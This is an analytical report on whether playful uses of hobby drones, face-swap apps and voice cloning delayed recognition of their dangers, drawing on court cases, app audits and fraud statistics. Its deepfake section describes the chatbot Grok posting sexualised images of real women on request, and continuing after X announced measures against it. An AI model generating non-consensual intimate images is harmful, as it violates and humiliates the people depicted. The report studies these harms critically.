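The FAA kept its power to act against individual flyers who endangered other aircraft. Hanson (2012), in *Congress Acts to Protect Aeromodeling*, told the association's members that their exemption had this limit.

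The first condition is the clearest example in these cases of a technology getting lighter treatment because people used it for play. Two people could fly identical quadcopters over the same field, one for fun and one to inspect a crop, and only the second would have to follow the new rules the FAA was writing.

By 2015 quadcopters were flying near airliners, and one had crash-landed inside the White House fence. That December the FAA required owners of drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds to register, for $5. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft* notes that the penalties for failing to register went up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a model flyer in Washington, sued, represented himself and won. In Taylor v. Huerta, on 19 May 2017, Judge Brett Kavanaugh held that the registration requirement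 was a rule about model aircraft and that Congress had forbidden such rules. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. Spivak and Deeks thought the case was a little closer, since the FAA could present registration as a way of enforcing safety, but they agreed that the new duties and penalties probably made it a new rule.

The ruling also had defenders outside the hobby. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful* argued that only Congress may rewrite a statute, and noted that the rules for commercial drones still stood. On the other side, *FAA’s Model Aircraft Registration Rule Doesn’t Fly with the D.C. Circuit* predicted that the ruling would cause trouble for security officials, who wanted every drone to identify itself by radio.

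Congress restored registration that December, after the hobby exemption had suspended it for less than seven months. Taylor sued again, this time over the FAA's 2016 operating rules for small drones, and lost. In July 2018 Garland held that the exemption protected only aircraft that met all five conditions, and that the FAA could regulate any other hobby drone. Congress repealed section 336 on 5 October 2018 and replaced it with a narrower exception for limited recreational flying, according to the FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft; Withdrawal* (2019).

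### The clubs and the companies

The push for repeal came partly from people who sold drone services. In April 2018 the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group, published *Hobbyist and Model Aircraft Should be Regulated by the FAA*, calling on Congress to bring hobbyists under a revised version of the commercial rules. According to JD Supra's summary, the Alliance argued that treating hobby and commercial pilots differently was a safety risk in shared airspace, and that many owners wrongly believed the exemption covered them even if they had nothing to do with a flying club.

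The companies had an interest in calling for stricter treatment of amateurs. According to *The Argument Over Section 336* (McNabb, 2018), their call followed a run of bad publicity for the drone industry, and stricter treatment of amateurs would have protected the professionals' reputation. But the companies were right that a drone is just as dangerous to an airliner's engine whatever the reason for flying it.

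The Academy of Model Aeronautics replied the next day. It said it had safely managed flyers for more than eighty years and now had 200,000 members, which spared an overstretched FAA a good deal of work. It argued that model flyers had helped develop drones since the 1930s and that repeal would stop people from tinkering. It was willing to clarify who was covered, and accepted that more capable drones should identify themselves remotely. It objected to for-profit companies dictating a law that would abolish part of a hobby with a strong safety record.

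The association was right about its own members, but even if all 200,000 had been on the 2017 register, they would have made up only about a quarter of the hobbyists there. The other three quarters had bought a drone without joining the organisation whose record justified the exemption. Strictly read, section 336 did not protect most of them, because they were flying outside any club's programme. The companies' complaint that owners misunderstood the law was therefore strong, but it was also a reason to explain and enforce the exemption's conditions, which is roughly what the association wanted.

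### Ukraine, and the police

The next weapon came from a second hobby, drone racing, in which pilots wear goggles that show the view from the aircraft's nose and fly small, fast quadcopters around a course. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian and then Russian soldiers fitted these first-person-view drones with explosives and flew them into vehicles, trenches and individual men. The drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukraine was making more than a million a year by 2024, and by 2025 its commanders were attributing most battlefield casualties to drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched first-person-view drones, 117 by the government's count, from trucks it had parked near air bases deep inside Russia, and destroyed or damaged a number of bombers. The attack relied on trucks, which the reader of 2006 had thought would make the idea impractical.

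In October 2016 Rassler wrote, correctly, that terrorists' drones had not yet altered the course of any conflict, but he expected more and worse uses of them. Within a decade, states had made much greater use of such drones than terrorists had.

American law on stopping hostile drones developed more slowly than the drones did, because a drone is legally an aircraft, and jamming or hacking one can break laws on aircraft sabotage, surveillance and computer privacy. Congress let the armed forces disable drones over certain bases in December 2016. The White House asked for much wider powers in 2017, which Spivak and Deeks found odd while section 336 still stopped the FAA from regulating the same machines. The act that repealed section 336 in October 2018 also gave the departments of Justice and Homeland Security power to track and bring down threatening drones. Rules requiring most drones to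 broadcast their identity followed in January 2021, and the FAA began to enforce them fully in March 2024. State and local police gained comparable powers, with training requirements, only through a defence act of December 2025.

### How much of the delay came from play

For deliberate attacks, the dates are these:

| | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First popular playful use | 2010 | Quadcopters for beginners go on sale |
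| First specific expert warning | 2002 to 2004 | Testimony to Congress; Miasnikov's report |
| First documented serious harm | October 2016 | Hidden bomb kills two Kurdish soldiers |
| First binding response | December 2016 | US forces may disable drones over some bases; civilian agencies follow in 2018 |

The danger of accidents was recognised at a different time, because the registration rule of December 2015 was a binding response to them. Either way, recognition took between five and nine years, compared with more than twenty for the shoe-fitting machine. Counting from the model aeroplanes of the 1930s would make the lag about eighty years, but for most of that time model planes were poor weapons, so there was little danger to recognise.

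Play did cause some delay through the law. Hobbyists' letters and goodwill toward their hobby helped persuade Congress to write an exemption for recreational flying. The exemption left the flyers it covered without compulsory registration for seven months and caused some unknown part of the wait for remote identification. The FAA itself doesn't seem to have been slower to regulate amateurs than professionals, since it issued the registration rule six months before its general rules for commercial flights.

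For the most part, though, the exemption became outdated because different people began flying. Legislators in 2011 were thinking of club members, whose safety record was real but was no guide to how hundreds of thousands of people outside the clubs would fly drones with cameras. They could have known better, since quadcopters were already in the shops and Ferdaus was already in custody, but few people in any field of law anticipate who will be buying a product five years later.

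None of this had much to do with Mosul. An American registration number would not have kept a $650 quadcopter out of Iraq, and the international agreement that limits exports of missiles and large drones excludes small ones because of their short range and light payload, regardless of their use. The gap in police powers is also hard to attribute to the playful image of drones. It lasted until nine years after the first deaths, through a war in which drones killed people on camera every day, and by then hardly anyone can have thought of them as toys.

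## Face-swap apps and sexual deepfakes

Phone apps let people swap faces for fun two years before anyone had heard of deepfakes, but they did not use the technology that later did the harm. When that technology reached the public in late 2017, people used it for sexual images first and for jokes a few weeks later. The case is therefore a weaker example of playful uses dulling people to danger than it would seem if it were simply listed among other dangerous toys.

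### Filters, then fakes

Laan Labs released Face Swap Live on 14 December 2015. The app showed two people in front of a phone's camera with their faces swapped. It became Apple's second best-selling paid app of 2016, and Snapchat soon offered a similar filter for free.

A filter of that kind works only on the picture it is given. The software finds landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, stretches one face until its landmarks line up with the other's, and blends the edges. The result was funny because it usually looked like a badly fitting mask.

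Deepfake software instead learned what a particular person looks like from hundreds or thousands of pictures. In the version that spread in late 2017, a neural network called an encoder, E, squeezed each picture into a short list of numbers. Two more networks, the decoders D_A and D_B, learned to rebuild person A's face and person B's face from those numbers. Training adjusted all three networks to reduce the total error

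|x_A − D_A(E(x_A))| + |x_B − D_B(E(x_B))|

where x_A and x_B are pictures of A and B. Because both people shared one encoder, its numbers came to describe what any two faces have in common, such as pose, expression and lighting. To make a fake, the user ran a frame of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder. The output, D_B(E(x_A)), was B's face with A's expression, and repeating the step for every frame gave a video. This took a good graphics card and a lot of patience. Many newer apps rely on networks that have already learned from a great many faces, so one photograph of the target is enough.

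*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how Reddit users made dozens of fake nude images of famous women in December 2017. In January 2018, a program called FakeApp made the method usable by people who couldn't write code, and soon they were putting Nicolas Cage's face into films he never appeared in. The Reddit users' forum, r/deepfakes, had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it that February. The comic and sexual face swaps were made with the same software and, at first, by largely the same people.

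Polished phone apps arrived later. Zao, which put a user's face into well-known film scenes, topped China's free app chart within days of its release in August 2019. Most complaints concerned privacy, because the app's terms gave the company sweeping rights over users' faces. Two months earlier, the press had exposed DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and its makers withdrew it almost at once. Ding and colleagues put its active users at more than 95,000 and note that it could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

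By the time most people could make face-swaps with machine learning on a phone, the sexual use of the technique was already public knowledge. If an innocent phase dulled anybody's judgement, it must have been the two earlier years of filters, by making face-swapping in general seem silly.

### Which danger people saw

Face-swap apps do not seem to have kept reporters from noticing the danger of deepfakes. Samantha Cole of the technology site Motherboard wrote about the Reddit videos in December 2017, and quoted an AI researcher who wanted a loud public debate about them. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had published a warning about what deepfakes could do to privacy, democracy and national security by late February 2018, which is fast for legal scholarship.

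Attention then shifted from the sexual harm deepfakes were already causing to the harm they might cause through disinformation. Citron knew the sexual side well, having argued in 2014, with Mary Anne Franks, for laws against "revenge porn", the sharing of real intimate images without consent. But her 2019 Foreign Affairs essay with Chesney was titled *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*. That June, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes as a national security problem.

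A few months later Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, reported that it had found 14,678 deepfake videos online and that 96 per cent of them were non-consensual pornography. That same year, a British government advisory body said it had yet to see a convincing deepfake of a politician that could distort public debate (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, *Behind the Deepfake*, 2024).

Deeptrace's 96 per cent figure covers only the deepfakes it found on public websites. The count would have missed most clips that people made on their phones and sent to friends, so it does not show that 96 per cent of all face-swapping was abusive. Still, anyone who went looking for deepfakes in 2019 would have found sexual abuse nearly every time and political deception hardly ever.

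One good reason to worry about political deepfakes was that a single convincing fake of a president declaring war could do more damage than thousands of other videos. A less respectable reason was that legislators could easily imagine themselves as the victims. The women in sexual deepfakes had less influence, and some of them were actresses whom the public was used to seeing as acceptable targets. Neither reason has much to do with playful face swaps, such as those of Nicolas Cage.

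Private individuals were already being hurt. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand in which 14.1 per cent said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a fake or altered intimate image of them. The figure includes images made with ordinary editing software, so it overstates the role of deepfakes.

### What people think of deepfakes

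Sippy and colleagues' own survey is now more than two years old, but it allows a rough check on the dulling claim. Between 31 May and 5 June 2024 they questioned 1,403 British adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. About half (49.3 per cent) had come across deepfakes made for entertainment or education, 18.8 per cent had come across deepfake pornography, and 8.1 per cent had made a deepfake of some kind. The typical person's experience was therefore of harmless deepfakes. Yet 90.4 per cent were somewhat or very concerned about the technology's spread, and 89.6 per cent were concerned that it would add to misogyny and online violence against women.

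These percentages are weaker evidence against the dulling claim than they seem. People can easily tick "concerned" on a list of eight alarming consequences without worrying much about them. The percentages also don't show whether people who had laughed at a deepfake worried less than people who had never seen one. Men reported seeing more deepfakes, and women reported more fear of becoming a target. Dulling would produce this pattern, but the fact that women are the usual targets is enough to explain their greater fear.

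The survey also estimated how many people had seen political deepfakes. It asked about six fakes of British politicians that had circulated online and several others that the researchers had invented. On average, 9.1 per cent of people remembered seeing one that had circulated, and 3.5 per cent remembered seeing one that never existed. Sippy and colleagues subtracted the false memories and estimated true exposure at 5.7 per cent. Even so, 87.4 per cent were concerned about deepfakes affecting elections.

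Public awareness seems to have come late and then grown quickly. In 2022 the identity-verification company iProov found that 71 per cent of people in eight countries did not know what a deepfake was. In the British survey two years later, 82.7 per cent had heard the word. The samples and questions differ, so the real change was probably smaller. Still, the 2022 figure suggests that for the first four or five years most people had no view of deepfakes at all, dulled or otherwise. Sippy and colleagues suspect that well-known fakes of politicians and of celebrities such as Taylor Swift raised awareness.

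People who expect to be targets can find the idea of a fun deepfake baffling. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45, including students, professionals and homemakers, for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*. One woman compared deepfakes to a weapon and said, "This can never be fun!" A 23-year-old student said she had to resign from every student organisation she belonged to after classmates passed around sexual images with her face on them. Her mother told her to give up her studies. The student did not go to the police because she thought a complaint would bring more publicity.

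One of the interviews does show playful use making someone less cautious. A woman and her boyfriend had used an app to make videos of themselves kissing and hugging, for fun. They broke up, she married someone else, and the former boyfriend sent the videos to her husband. "I never imagined he would use something so personal out of revenge," she said. Her trust in him probably explains her mistake just as well as the fun does, and people also misjudge their partners when no app is involved.

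The study included only fifteen women, recruited partly through one another's contacts, so it can't show how common these views are. But it does show that a technology may seem playful mainly to the people it does not threaten. One participant, an NGO worker who had travelled around the country, said most people she met did not know such fakes could exist. That ignorance kept the danger hidden, as did the shame that stopped victims from talking about it.

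### Apps that promise a laugh

Playful face-swap apps are still on sale. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested how well these apps guard against abuse. The researchers, from Cornell and Georgetown universities, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They could test 155, because the rest were no longer available, crashed, lacked the feature, or let users put a face only into the developer's own pictures or into video.

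To each of the 155 they gave four pairs of images, each made up of a clothed person's face and a nude body. All the people were AI-generated, so that the test itself would not abuse anyone. They used the apps as any customer would, with no tricks to get round a filter. The results were:

- 109 apps (70 per cent) made the sexual image every time.
- 16 made it for at least one pair and refused at least one.
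- 30 refused all four.

Half of the 16 inconsistent apps failed only on images of people with dark skin. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit material and then produced it anyway.

Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reported that Android users had downloaded the unsafe apps almost 60 million times. None of the app descriptions mentioned making nude images, and Indicator found that a typical sales pitch began "Want to make your friends laugh?" The audit measured only what the apps allow, so the download count is not evidence that many users made anything sexual.

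In the audit, the researchers classed 38 of the 155 apps as sold for entertainment or creative use. These included 27 of the 109 unsafe apps (24.8 per cent) and 11 of the other 46 (23.9 per cent). The ratio of these rates, which is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, is 1.04, so learning that an app was sold as fun would hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether it was safe. Daffalla and colleagues likewise found no significant link between how an app advertised itself and how it behaved.

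The app stores did treat apps differently according to how they were described. Apple and Google have begun to remove "nudification" apps, which advertise the ability to undress people, while apps with the same ability and a more innocent description stay up. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* described apps that look harmless in Apple's store but advertise on other platforms that they can make sexual images. The American exemption for hobby drones similarly treats the same machine differently according to its stated purpose. But an app can look harmless without being presented as entertainment. Another 23 of the tested apps gave no reason for swapping faces, and the stores were selling them too, although 13 of them were unsafe.

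A rule about capability seems to work better. Four in five of the iPhone apps were unsafe, compared with 59 per cent of the Android ones. Daffalla and colleagues think this may be because Google requires apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple has no specific rule about it. Zeng told Indicator that the scale of the problem was "pretty surprising" but the reasons were less so, since neither the developers nor the two companies were taking the necessary precautions.

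### The bikini requests

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let its chatbot Grok edit pictures on X, the social network Musk also owns. Users could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly beneath it. Many users treated this as a running joke, and Musk answered some of the bikini pictures with laughing emojis.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that the feature let an abuser create and publish a fake with a single public reply on X. Previously, an abuser had to find a tool, upload a picture of the victim, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere.

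Estimates of the scale vary. Daffalla and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 images an hour before X put the feature behind a paywall. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people, including some of children, in the weeks after the launch. Even at a constant 6,700 an hour, Grok would have needed more than twelve days to make two million images, so the Center probably used a broader definition of "sexualised".

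Playful use of the technology did not delay Britain's online safety regulator for long, if at all. According to Ofcom (2026), the regulator contacted X on Monday 5 January, gave the company until that Friday to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Britain's privacy regulator followed on 3 February.

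So the joke delayed official recognition by a couple of weeks at most. Ofcom could move quickly because Parliament had already passed a law requiring platforms to deal with such images, and because people already knew what a sexual deepfake was by 2026. The people who were slow to take the danger seriously worked at the company, which had a product to promote.

Ofcom has taken much longer to act on the danger than to recognise it. On 3 February it explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, so it could not investigate illegal images made in the standalone Grok app. The 14 October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed that the case was still open after nine months, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a fault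 that let some accounts see pornography without proving their age. A fine could reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), relaying Reuters, said Grok had still been making sexualised images on request even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Fontana and colleagues measured how much of the abuse continued after the outcry. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and gathered about two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could analyse 50,041. An AI model identified likely abuse, and people checked its judgement. Of these conversations, between 2.94 and 3.05 per cent, or roughly 1,500, ended in a sexualised image of a real person who had not agreed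 to it. Such cases appeared throughout the five weeks.

All of this happened after X announced its measures. There is no January figure from the same method, so we can't tell how much the measures achieved. They may have achieved a lot, but they did not end the practice. About four in five of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and 22.7 per cent were private individuals. Many requests still resembled dressing-up games, with costume changes in 28.4 per cent of the abusive conversations. The other 97 per cent of image conversations contained no such abuse, which may help users keep thinking of the feature as a toy.

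### What the law now covers

English law first punished the sharing of fake intimate images and now also punishes their creation. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covered sharing and threats to share. In April 2024 the government announced an offence of making such images, but its bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election. Under a later act, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to, became a crime on 6 February 2026. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also made it an offence to supply tools for generating these images. In September Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop the images spreading.

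American federal law is narrower. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated, but not to create or possess them. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. State laws fill some of the gaps. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several punish the "creation" of a fake without specifying whether the creator is the user, the app or the company that trained the model.

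For apps sold as fun, it matters whether a law is based on what a tool is for or on what it can do. Mai and colleagues put English law in the first group, along with a Texas act that prohibits AI systems whose sole intent is to produce the material. An app advertised as a way to make your friends laugh will usually fall outside such laws. Minnesota instead forbids whoever controls a website or app to let users "nudify" an identifiable person, whatever the advertised purpose, unless the user has to supply real technical or artistic skill. That would probably cover many of the 109 apps. Legislators have a decent reason to prefer tests of intent, because much ordinary image software can be abused, but those tests give some legal value to describing an app as playful.

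It is unclear whether the American law has reduced the abuse. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the House of Representatives' vote for the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and the closure on 5 May of MrDeepfakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. They tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum, they compared the deepfake section with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the forum's other pornographic sections that had moved in step with the deepfake section before the vote. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterwards.

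If the law had frightened people off, the deepfake sections should have fallen below their controls. They rose above them instead:

| Forum section | Average weekly posts compared with control |
|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 |

Two other sections of Website B showed no significant change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 per cent were requests for sexual fakes, often of girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

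The study cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure, since users of a site that has just shut will turn up elsewhere. Website A began to outpace its control in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for part of April. AI tools were also improving all year, which would increase activity in the deepfake sections but not the others. Most importantly, the data end in September 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the 48-hour removal system. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro showed that passing a law did not deter these users, but it is too early to know whether enforcing it will.

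### Whose recognition was late

The dates depend on whether a 2015 filter and a 2017 deepfake count as the same capability.

| | If filters count | If only learned face-swapping counts |
|---|---|---|
| First popular playful use | December 2015 | January 2018 |
| First specific expert warning | December 2017 | December 2017 |
| First documented serious harm | December 2017 | December 2017 |
| First binding response | February 2018 (Reddit's ban); July 2019 (Virginia's law) | The same |

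In the second column, the warning and the harm both came before the playful use. Reddit acted within about two months of the first press reports, and Virginia extended its revenge-porn law to deepfakes after eighteen months. Both responses were very quick compared with the response to shoe-shop X-rays.

National legislatures were slow to respond. Congress did not act until May 2025, almost seven and a half years after the Reddit videos, and making a sexual deepfake became a crime in England just over eight years after them. App stores were even slower, and in May 2026 they were still selling 109 apps that could make sexual deepfakes.

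Revenge porn offers a fairly good test of whether play caused the delay in legislating against sexual deepfakes, because it involved similar victims and websites but nobody thought of it as a toy. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro trace the spread of state laws against revenge porn to the early 2010s, and 48 states had some such law by 2023, but bills in Congress kept failing. The Take It Down Act finally created a federal crime covering both real and fake images. Revenge porn had therefore waited longer for a federal criminal law than deepfakes had, despite having no playful phase. This is partly because campaigners against deepfakes could build on a decade of work against revenge porn, so the comparison slightly understates any delay that play caused. Even so, if play had been the main obstacle in Congress, we would expect a law against real images to have passed years earlier.

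## Voice cloning

Voice-cloning software analyses a sample of a person's speech and can then speak any text in that person's voice. It became a popular source of jokes in early 2023. By then experts had been warning about it for six years, and one of its developers had argued that people would be safer once they had all heard what it could do.

### Adobe and Lyrebird

In early November 2016 the software company Adobe demonstrated an experimental program called VoCo at its annual conference, with the comedian Jordan Peele as host. The developer, Zeyu Jin, had a recording of Peele's comedy partner, Keegan-Michael Key, saying that he had jumped on the bed and kissed his dog and his wife after an award nomination. Jin deleted some words from the transcript and typed in others, and seconds later the program played audio of Key saying that he had kissed Peele three times. A Vice report described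 the result as seamless and opened by suggesting pranks that readers could play with the program on their neighbours and little brothers.

Jin told the audience not to worry, because Adobe was working on ways to make forgeries detectable. According to IT Business' *Future Adobe products could let you put words into someone’s mouth*, he also hoped people would have the "personal constraint" not to misuse the program. The jokes did not delay the warnings. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), published within about a week of the show, already mentioned the misgivings of Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling. HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words* relayed his concern that lawyers and journalists would find it harder to use recordings as evidence. Adobe never released VoCo as a product.

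Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, took the opposite course in April 2017. It published a conversation about itself between the cloned voices of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. According to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, the company planned to sell the system to developers for uses such as audiobooks and speech for people with disabilities. An ethics statement on its website listed dangers that included fraud and misleading diplomats, according to The Robot Report. The Next Web (2017) quotes Lyrebird as saying it wanted to "ensure that there will be no such risks" by making the technology available to anyone. The company hoped everyone would soon know that copying a voice was possible.

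This is the alerting claim used as a reason to release the software. The reasoning seems to be that a forged recording does damage only because people believe recordings, so forgeries will become harmless once everybody knows that software can copy a voice. Keeping the software secret would presumably be worse, since a few people would have it while everyone else still believed recordings. Photoshop was an encouraging precedent, because it had taught people that photographs can be faked.

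The Robot Report was not sure that Lyrebird's answer was adequate. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that it would probably still be possible to detect tampering with a recording, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check." He heard a buzz in Lyrebird's voices and no breathing, and thought convincing real-time copies were a few years off.

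Schneier (2017), a security writer who had mocked the scare about exploding model planes, took this danger seriously from the start. In *Forging Voice*, a blog post of 4 May, he worried about real-time copies. He thought the larger risk was an attacker on the telephone who could impersonate someone the victim knows. "I don't think we're ready for this," he wrote, because people use voices to confirm identity all the time. Lyrebird's argument works poorly for such a call. A judge can send a suspicious recording to an expert, but a father who hears his daughter crying on the phone has to decide at once, and doubting her may feel like the bigger risk.

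Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's readers, was more hopeful. He wrote that banks had trusted faxes as they trusted posted letters until they were defrauded once or twice, and that people would adapt to cloned voices too. His claim is more modest than Lyrebird's, since in his example people adapted only after fraud had occurred.

### ElevenLabs' first month

Many people began cloning voices for fun when the start-up ElevenLabs released a public test version of its software. Gizmodo Australia gives the date as 23 January 2023. Users uploaded about a minute of anyone's speech and typed what they wanted the voice to say.

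The following Sunday, users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted clips of cloned celebrity voices. The actress Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*, and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Vice, which broke the story, said the clips ranged from harmless to violent and racist. The Verge's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, listed memes and erotica alongside hate speech and noted "a complete lack of safeguards". In another clip, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, a clone of Joe Biden's voice announced that American troops were going into Ukraine.

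ElevenLabs responded on the Monday with a public message that began "Crazy weekend". The company said that most uses were positive but it was seeing more misuse, and that it could trace any clip to the account that had made it. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* reports that the company then stopped free users from cloning voices, announced a detection tool and said it would ban accounts reported for harmful content. Requiring a paid account was a low barrier, as one user told BuzzFeed News that a basic account had cost $1 for the first month.

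The comedy craze began two weeks after the 4chan clips. Know Your Meme's *AI Presidents Gaming / Biden and Trump Gaming* dates it to 12 February, when a student in Oklahoma who goes by Pade posted a video of Trump, Obama, Biden, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush playing the video game Halo 3. Imitations followed within days. Two human impressionists had made a similar video in 2021, before the software existed. In a video posted on 19 February and watched by more than a million people, a fake Biden confessed that he had bought a zoo after watching the film *We Bought a Zoo* and now regretted it.

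People abused ElevenLabs' tool slightly before the best-known jokes were made with it, so there was never a period when the public used it only playfully.

Reporters covered the abuse as news and the jokes as lighter features, but the jokes did not crowd out coverage of the abuse. A Fortune (2023) article published the day before Pade's video included the line "The monster is already on the loose." BuzzFeed's cheerful piece on the zoo clip also covered Watson and *Mein Kampf* and quoted the deepfake expert Henry Ajder on which fakes concerned him.

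The comedians also knew about the danger. Zach Silberberg, who made the zoo clip, told BuzzFeed that he had at first thought the technology was "deeply, deeply evil stuff" and wanted nothing to do with it. Then he saw a fake of the podcaster Joe Rogan talking about Lego, loved it, and made dozens of clips himself. Of the examples here, this comes closest to fun making someone less wary, but it changed what Silberberg did more than what he believed. He still hoped such fakes would stay harmless, but said he knew they wouldn't.

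Ajder thought the jokes were fairly safe because the situations were absurd and the speakers were famous. He was more interested in what would happen to lesser-known politicians and private individuals. This is a problem for the claim that playful uses alert people to the danger. Someone who knows voice cloning from a fake president complaining about a zoo may expect fakes to be ridiculous and fail to suspect a competent fraudster's call.

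### From 20 minutes to a few seconds

VoCo needed about 20 minutes of speech because it built a library of the speaker's phonemes, the units of sound that make up words. Lyrebird's neural network first learned what many speakers' voices had in common, much as the shared encoder in face-swap software learns what faces have in common. It then needed only enough speech to work out how a new voice differed, and the company said one minute was enough. In *Voice Cloning with Very Short Samples*, Schneier later cited research that had cloned voices in several languages from samples of one to twelve seconds. These lengths don't measure the quality of the clones, and a longer sample still helps.

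The amount of recorded speech that cloning software needs determines whose voice a stranger can copy. Twenty minutes of clean speech is easy to find for actors, politicians and podcasters, and Pade said he chose presidents for his jokes partly because samples of their voices were easy to get. Ten seconds is available for almost anyone who has posted a holiday video. The jokes did not reduce the amount of speech needed, and software would have become able to copy a teenager's voice from a TikTok video even if nobody had made clips of presidents playing Halo. Thousands more fake Biden clips would have put few families at risk if the software still needed 20 minutes of speech.

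Voice cloning has also become faster, as Schneier expected. In April 2026, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published letters from Senator Maggie Hassan to four voice-cloning companies. Hassan cited a September 2025 study by the security firm NCC Group, which found that people with limited skill and money could now get the tools to clone a voice during a live conversation.

### What it has cost

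Criminals used cloned voices before the public played with them. Hassan's letters describe a manager at a British energy company who wired more than $240,000 abroad in 2019 on instructions from a clone of his boss's voice. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorised $35 million in transfers for a caller who sounded like a client. The Washington Post hedged its headline on the 2019 theft with the word "reportedly", and it is hard to rule out a talented mimic without a recording.

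In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. A New Orleans magician said that a Democratic consultant had paid him to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, later fined the consultant $6 million for the calls. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

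The FCC made its general ruling on 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the calls. It held that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so most automated calls using one were illegal unless the recipient had agreed to them. The FCC could act that fast because it only had to interpret an existing law. The ruling added little protection against criminals who phone one family at a time, since fraud was already illegal.

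The newest official figures on losses come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. The centre received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, was still citing the complaint count on 1 December, just after a sentence about cloned voices, but most of the money went in other ways:

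| Type of fraud | Losses linked to AI, 2025 | All reported losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion |
| "Distress" calls from a supposed relative | just over $5 million | not listed separately |

Investment scams use AI mainly to write messages to victims, though some also use cloned celebrities. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, usually in writing but sometimes with a cloned voice, to get a firm to send money. Schneier's warning best fits the distress call, whose victims reported less than 1 per cent of AI-related losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts the year's total losses to online crime at $21 billion, and AI-related losses were about 4 per cent of that.

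The true figures are probably higher, because many victims don't realise that AI was involved, as the FBI notes of investment scams. But some victims may wrongly believe that they heard a cloned voice. Criminals were making fake-grandchild calls long before voice cloning, and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobs for a child's. In 2025 a court sentenced a New York man for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. One victim remembered "my son's voice full of terror", which could have been a clone or a person acting convincingly over a poor phone connection.

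### A box to tick

In 2024, the news outlet Proof examined eight voice cloning services and found that most made little or no attempt to check whether speakers had agreed to have their voices cloned. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* faulted four of six companies for failing to take basic steps to confirm consent. NBC Miami names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission. A fifth, Resemble AI, required a live recording, but the testers got round that by playing a recording from a computer.

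Only Descript had a somewhat effective check, which required the speaker to record a specific statement of consent. In 2019, Descript had bought Lyrebird, a start-up that once proposed to make voice copying available to anyone.

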